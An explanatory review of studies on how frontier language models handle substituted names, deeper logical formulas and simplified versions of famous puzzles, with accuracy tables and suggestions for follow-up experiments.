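Substitution tests on reasoning problems usually change names, numbers or wording. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes two influential examples from 2024. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang and colleagues changed the names in well-known problems about logical fallacies, mentioned celebrities, added irrelevant details and replaced words such as "all" with synonyms. They used the term "token bias" for the way models' answers changed even though the logic stayed the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and added irrelevant information. Common models did worse after either change.

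Only some of these changes are pure substitutions. An irrelevant sentence gives the model something new to ignore, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder or easier. Both studies also tested models from before 2025, so their results do not show what current systems can do.

Malek and colleagues ran a cleaner test on seven models. Each problem gives a logical formula, and the model must choose its negation from four options. The statements in the formula are named with single letters, words about films or random 20-character strings. Formulas are up to 4, 8 or 12 levels deep, and deeper ones take more steps to negate. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over six of the models.

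| Maximum depth | Letters | Film words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 81 | 75 | 70 |
| 12 | 63 | 57 | 55 |

The averages exclude DeepSeek R1, which scored about 15 per cent on the easiest problems with every kind of name. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so something other than the names must have lowered its score, perhaps the format of its answers.

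Strange names therefore made no difference on average for simple formulas and lowered scores by about ten points for deeper ones. Malek and colleagues write that every model did best with letters, but their figures show exceptions. At depth 12, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent with letters, 80 with film words and 62 with random strings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 with letters and 82 with random strings. The scores are consistent with about 40 problems each, in which case many of the differences for single models could be due to chance.

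Depth could turn a very small effect of the names into a large one. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time with letters and 98 per cent with random strings. If one wrong step ruins the answer, then

5 steps: 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 with letters, 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 with random strings

40 steps: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 with letters, 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45 with random strings

The model would apply the rule to the new names almost as reliably at each step, but its score on long problems would drop by 22 points. Malek and colleagues found a likely source of such errors in the models' written reasoning, where they often abbreviated the random strings to single letters and sometimes copied names wrongly. The length of the names may explain part of the drop, but film words also lowered the scores, and most of them are probably only one or a few tokens long.

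### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

New wording can also help a model. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each slightly so that the answer became obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. But with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all become maroon.

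For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also wrote a reworded version, such as one about football fans who change teams when they meet. The logic stays the same, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. All nine models did better on the reworded versions than on the easy ones with the original wording. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
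|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The familiar wording seems to make the models recall the famous puzzle's solution, which is now wrong. The researchers read GPT-4o's solutions to all 97 easy puzzles and found that 76 contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number was 34. Similarly, in Chan and colleagues' experiment, Gemini Nano sometimes answered with a memorised city instead of the one in the prompt.

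OpenAI's o3 was the least affected. Rewording raised its score by five points, or about three puzzles, and in this group it did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals. When the researchers graded all 97 puzzles by hand, however, it scored 74 per cent on the easy versions and 88 per cent on the originals.

Some failures had nearly disappeared in the best models by mid-2025. Reasoning models could use strange names in short formulas, and o1 could count how often a letter occurs in a short passage. It solved every such problem within five attempts, whereas GPT-4o solved only 15 per cent. But DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, solved only 5 per cent, so training a model to reason at length was not always enough. If counting was the main obstacle in problems with shuffled alphabets, o1 should do well on those too.

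No one seems to have published a repeat of Malek and colleagues' tests on newer models, so it is unclear which of the other failures persist. The closest recent evidence is Guo and colleagues' copying experiment, in which GPT-5.5 and three other 2026 models copied random letters almost perfectly. Current models can therefore reproduce arbitrary sequences of familiar tokens, but copying a string is much easier than using its parts as names in a long argument.

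### What a score can establish

If a model does well on many problems with new symbols, it cannot have memorised the answers. But several mechanisms could produce the same score. A model might complete ABA patterns by binding variables or by copying the item two places back. GPT-4 with code solved letter strings by turning them into numbers. Even a correct answer may come from faulty reasoning. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but only because the argument that proves the original puzzle impossible no longer applied. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

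A model can also have a general mechanism and still score low. Wu and colleagues' transformer had a general method for following chains of variables, but its first-line shortcut interfered in programs of unusual length. A behavioural test that used only such programs would have made the model seem unable to bind variables. The kind of error can be more informative than the number of errors. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-2 Large consistently favoured one wrong answer.

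Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by changing one requirement at a time. In the letter-string problems, they could keep the invented alphabet but offer two answers to choose from, so the model doesn't have to produce the new string. In another version, they could state the rule in words, so the model only has to apply it. If accuracy recovered only when the rule was given, the difficulty would probably lie in finding the rule.

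With an open model, researchers could also examine the activations when it fails. Llama-3.1 70B has attention heads that carry the rule in letter-string problems with the ordinary alphabet. Researchers could take invented-alphabet problems that the model gets wrong and patch the outputs of these heads into a problem with ordinary letters. If the model then followed the right rule, it would have found the rule in the invented alphabet and failed only when applying it.
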